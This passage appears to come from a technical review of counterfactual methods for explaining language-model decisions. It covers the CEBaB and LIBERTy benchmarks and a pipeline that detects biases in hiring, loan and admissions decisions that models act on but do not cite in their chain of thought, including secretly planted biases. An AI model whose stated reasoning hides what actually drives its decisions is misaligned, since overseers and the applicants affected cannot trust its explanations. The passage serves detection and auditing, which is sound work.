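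Another possibility is that this kind of matching makes effects look too small. A network trained to predict labels places texts with similar predictions close together, so the nearest match tends to have nearly the same output. This adds little error when many true effects are small. On the restaurant reviews, where every edit changes the sentiment of some aspect, a similar method did no better than picking reviews at random. But shrinkage can't fully explain the results, since it wouldn't produce an order-faithfulness of 0.74.

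The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, ranks concepts only for a whole dataset. On that task it put about 41% of pairs in the right order, below the 50% expected by chance. Rewriting ordered about 60% correctly, and fine-tuned matching about 84%.

### Why rewriting won on one benchmark and lost on the other

Toker and colleagues argue that rewriting did well on CEBaB because language models edit short reviews much as people do, and badly on LIBERTy because the rewriter lacks the causal model. The results differ partly because CEBaB measures direct effects and LIBERTy measures total effects. CEBaB's crowdworkers held the other aspects fixed, whereas changing an applicant's gender in LIBERTy can also change the degree. Gemini could not infer that a given woman would have had a master's degree as a man. But someone testing whether a model penalises women, all else equal, would want the degree to stay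 the same.

But rewriting did worst on disease detection, where five of the seven symptoms don't affect any other concept, so their direct and total effects are the same. Naive matching also holds the other concepts fixed, yet it beat rewriting on all three datasets.

Regenerating the reference texts in full may explain more. Gemini edited an existing post, and a light edit can leave a model's output unchanged, while a newly written post will usually shift it at least slightly. The scores for Llama 3.1 on disease detection fit this explanation. Rewriting had an order-faithfulness of 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which suggests that many estimated differences were exactly zero and counted as disagreements.

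Toker and colleagues also compared four rewriting prompts on the CVs, using the three fine-tuned models.

| What the prompt tells Gemini, besides the change to make | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about other named concepts | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| All the concepts in the text ("Fix All") | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Which concepts are confounders, to keep fixed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
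| Which are confounders, to keep fixed, and which are consequences, which may change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

They describe the last prompt as the best and used it in the main comparison, but in their own results "Fix All" did better on both scores. Despite its name, "Fix All" as printed also lets causally linked concepts change. The choice of prompt hardly affects the ranking of methods, because the fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.28 on the same models and texts. None of the eight methods used double rewriting, so side effects of Gemini's style could have counted as effects of the concept.

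For GPT-4o's assessments of CVs, rewriting had the smallest error of any method (0.43, compared with 0.50 for the fine-tuned matching) but also the lowest order-faithfulness (0.60, compared with 0.65). The best method for this task therefore depends on whether one wants to estimate the sizes of effects or rank them.

Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly if those counterfactuals give the right output on average, and that methods that only look for patterns in existing data can fail. The results on LIBERTy show how far actual rewrites can be from giving the right output on average, at least when the reference is a regenerated text.

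The benchmark also yields effect sizes for the models themselves. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's class probabilities and find that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic concepts, which they attribute to training against bias. However, while GPT-4o scored 0.21 for gender on the CVs, the lowest of the five models, it scored 0.72 for race on the nurses' interviews, the highest. Even the score of 0.21 may not mean that GPT-4o uses gender, because changing gender can also change the applicant's education, and rewriting a text shifts the probabilities somewhat even if nothing important is different.

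### Screening for biases that nobody has listed

A benchmark starts with a list of concepts, but an auditor may not know which ones to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated both the search for concepts and the testing. They looked for attributes that change a language model's decision but aren't cited as a reason in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). They use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

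They studied three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, deciding on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and deciding on 1,500 synthetic university applications. The procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the inputs into ten groups by similarity and take three from each. Show these 30 to a language model, o3, and have it propose concepts that might sway a biased person.
2. For each concept, have another model write two versions of every input to be tested, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite.
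3. Have a third model judge up to 100 of these pairs. Drop the concept unless at least 75% of them change little else.
4. Drop concepts that the model under study already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
5. Run the model on both versions, starting with 200 inputs and adding more in stages. Stop when the evidence is strong enough or a clear result has become very unlikely.
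6. Report the concept if the difference is statistically significant and the model cites it in no more than 30% of the answers where the decision changed.

The third step removed 235 of 556 concepts, or 42%. For example, to test whether models prefer prestigious universities, the generator replaced an associate degree from a community college with a bachelor's degree from Harvard, which changes the level of the degree as well as the prestige. Attempts to vary only the length of a résumé failed because the longer versions contained more achievements.

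Like double rewriting, the pipeline compares two rewrites with each other. In one test of ethnicity, an applicant named Geoffrey Sullivan became Keisha Sullivan in one rewrite and Emily Sullivan in the other. Both rewrites also changed the applicant's gender, but the comparison is between two women.

### Testing pairs of decisions

Each pair of versions gives two yes-or-no decisions. If both are the same, the pair contains no evidence of an effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs where the decisions differ. Let $b$ be the number of inputs accepted only with the concept, $c$ the number accepted only without it, and $n$ the number of inputs tested:

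$$\text{effect}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The models sampled one answer to each version at a temperature of 0.7, so some decisions differ by chance. If the concept has no effect, these differences are equally likely in either direction, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. The larger $\chi^2$ is, the less likely it is that chance alone would produce such an imbalance.

One of the findings concerns Claude Sonnet 4 and a sentence about religion in a loan application. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. Over 2,500 applications,

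$$b-c=0.037\times2{,}500\approx93$$

so the minority versions received about 93 more approvals on balance. The reported p-value, the probability of an imbalance at least this large if religion had no effect, is 0.0000009. This corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of about 24, which implies that $b+c$ is about 93²/24 ≈ 360. The decision therefore changed in roughly 360 pairs, about 226 of them in favour of the minority religion and 133 against it. In the pairs where it changed, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its answers.

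A low p-value means less when one has tried many concepts. In the run with Claude Sonnet 4 on loans, 84 concepts reached the statistical test. Even if none had any effect, testing each at the usual threshold of 0.05 would flag about four. Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of concepts:

$$\frac{0.05}{84}\approx0.0006$$

This keeps the probability of any false alarm in the run at or below 5%. The religion result passes easily. They also set a stricter threshold at the early stages, since checking the data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. The correction covers each run separately, so about one of the 21 runs (seven models on three tasks) could still contain a false alarm.

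### What the screen found

The screen flagged 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Forty-six concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favoured women or minorities. The other six were new. QwQ-32B preferred job applicants who spoke Spanish, and three models preferred loan applications in correct English or a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence. All seven models date from 2025, and later versions may behave differently.

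The figure of 52 overstates the number of separate biases. Of GPT-4.1's six flagged effects in hiring, three measured gender through different edits and three measured race. Some edits swapped first names, others changed pronouns, and others added an explicit label. The repetition does help check whether the generator wrote better applications whenever it was adding a concept. If it had, adding "male" would have helped applicants as much as adding "female" did. The effects of "male" were negative and those of "female" positive, so the direction doesn't depend on which version the generator treated as having the concept.

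Some edited applications were implausible. In the printed example of the religion effect, an applicant called Miguel Garcia belongs to a Hindu community. This is possible but unusual, and the model may respond to the unusual combination as well as to the religion. The Spanish result is also hard to interpret, because the edits could add experience in translation or bilingual education. In a follow-up on four other models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had effects close to zero. The models might be responding to ethnicity rather than language skills, but each comparison used only 200 pairs and none remained statistically significant after the correction.

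A third of the flagged effects, 17 of 52, have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This seems to contradict the strict significance test, and the religion result shows the same tension. Its interval runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, which would normally go with a p-value of about 0.03 rather than one below a millionth. The likely reason is that Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two separate groups of applicants and ignores the pairing. Using the approximate counts above, a paired calculation gives

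$$\frac{93}{2{,}500}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{360-93^2/2{,}500}}{2{,}500}=0.037\pm0.015$$

or 2.2 to 5.2 points. The published intervals are therefore probably too wide, and an interval that includes zero is not a good reason to dismiss a flagged effect.

The sizes of the flagged effects are more likely to be too high than too low, because when a small effect passes a strict test, chance has usually made it look larger than it is. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend reading the sizes as lower bounds because their strict filters suppress borderline findings, but that reasoning applies to the number of biases, not to their sizes. The wording of the edits also affects the sizes. When the researchers generated new pairs for one gender concept and ran Gemma 3 12B on them, they got effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points from three attempts.

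### What the screen can miss

With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and the corrected threshold, the test reliably detects only effects of about four or five points or more. A gender effect appeared in all five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, but an ethnicity effect appeared in only two, so a concept that a single run doesn't flag may still affect the model's decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases through instructions to the model. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated openly. However, the instructions were always to approve one group and always to reject the other, so the test gives little evidence of how the pipeline performs on effects of three or four points.

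The screen often excludes the largest effects because the models mention them. In one hiring test, living near the workplace raised acceptance by 20 points, but the screen excluded this effect because the models discussed location openly. It flagged only three effects for Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because that model often comments on applicants' backgrounds. Even a remark that someone's heritage is irrelevant can count as a mention. A full list of what moves a decision therefore has to include the effects that the last step discards.

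The pipeline connects the two uses of counterfactuals by suggesting concepts from a few inputs and measuring their effects on many. The model that proposes concepts is not given the decisions, which avoids the selection problem of a flip search. But it can propose only concepts it predicts might sway a biased person, and a neural network may rely on features no person would consider. A flip search is better suited to finding such features. Since the pipeline also accepts a hand-written list of concepts, a researcher could add those suggested by a flip search and measure their effects in the same way.
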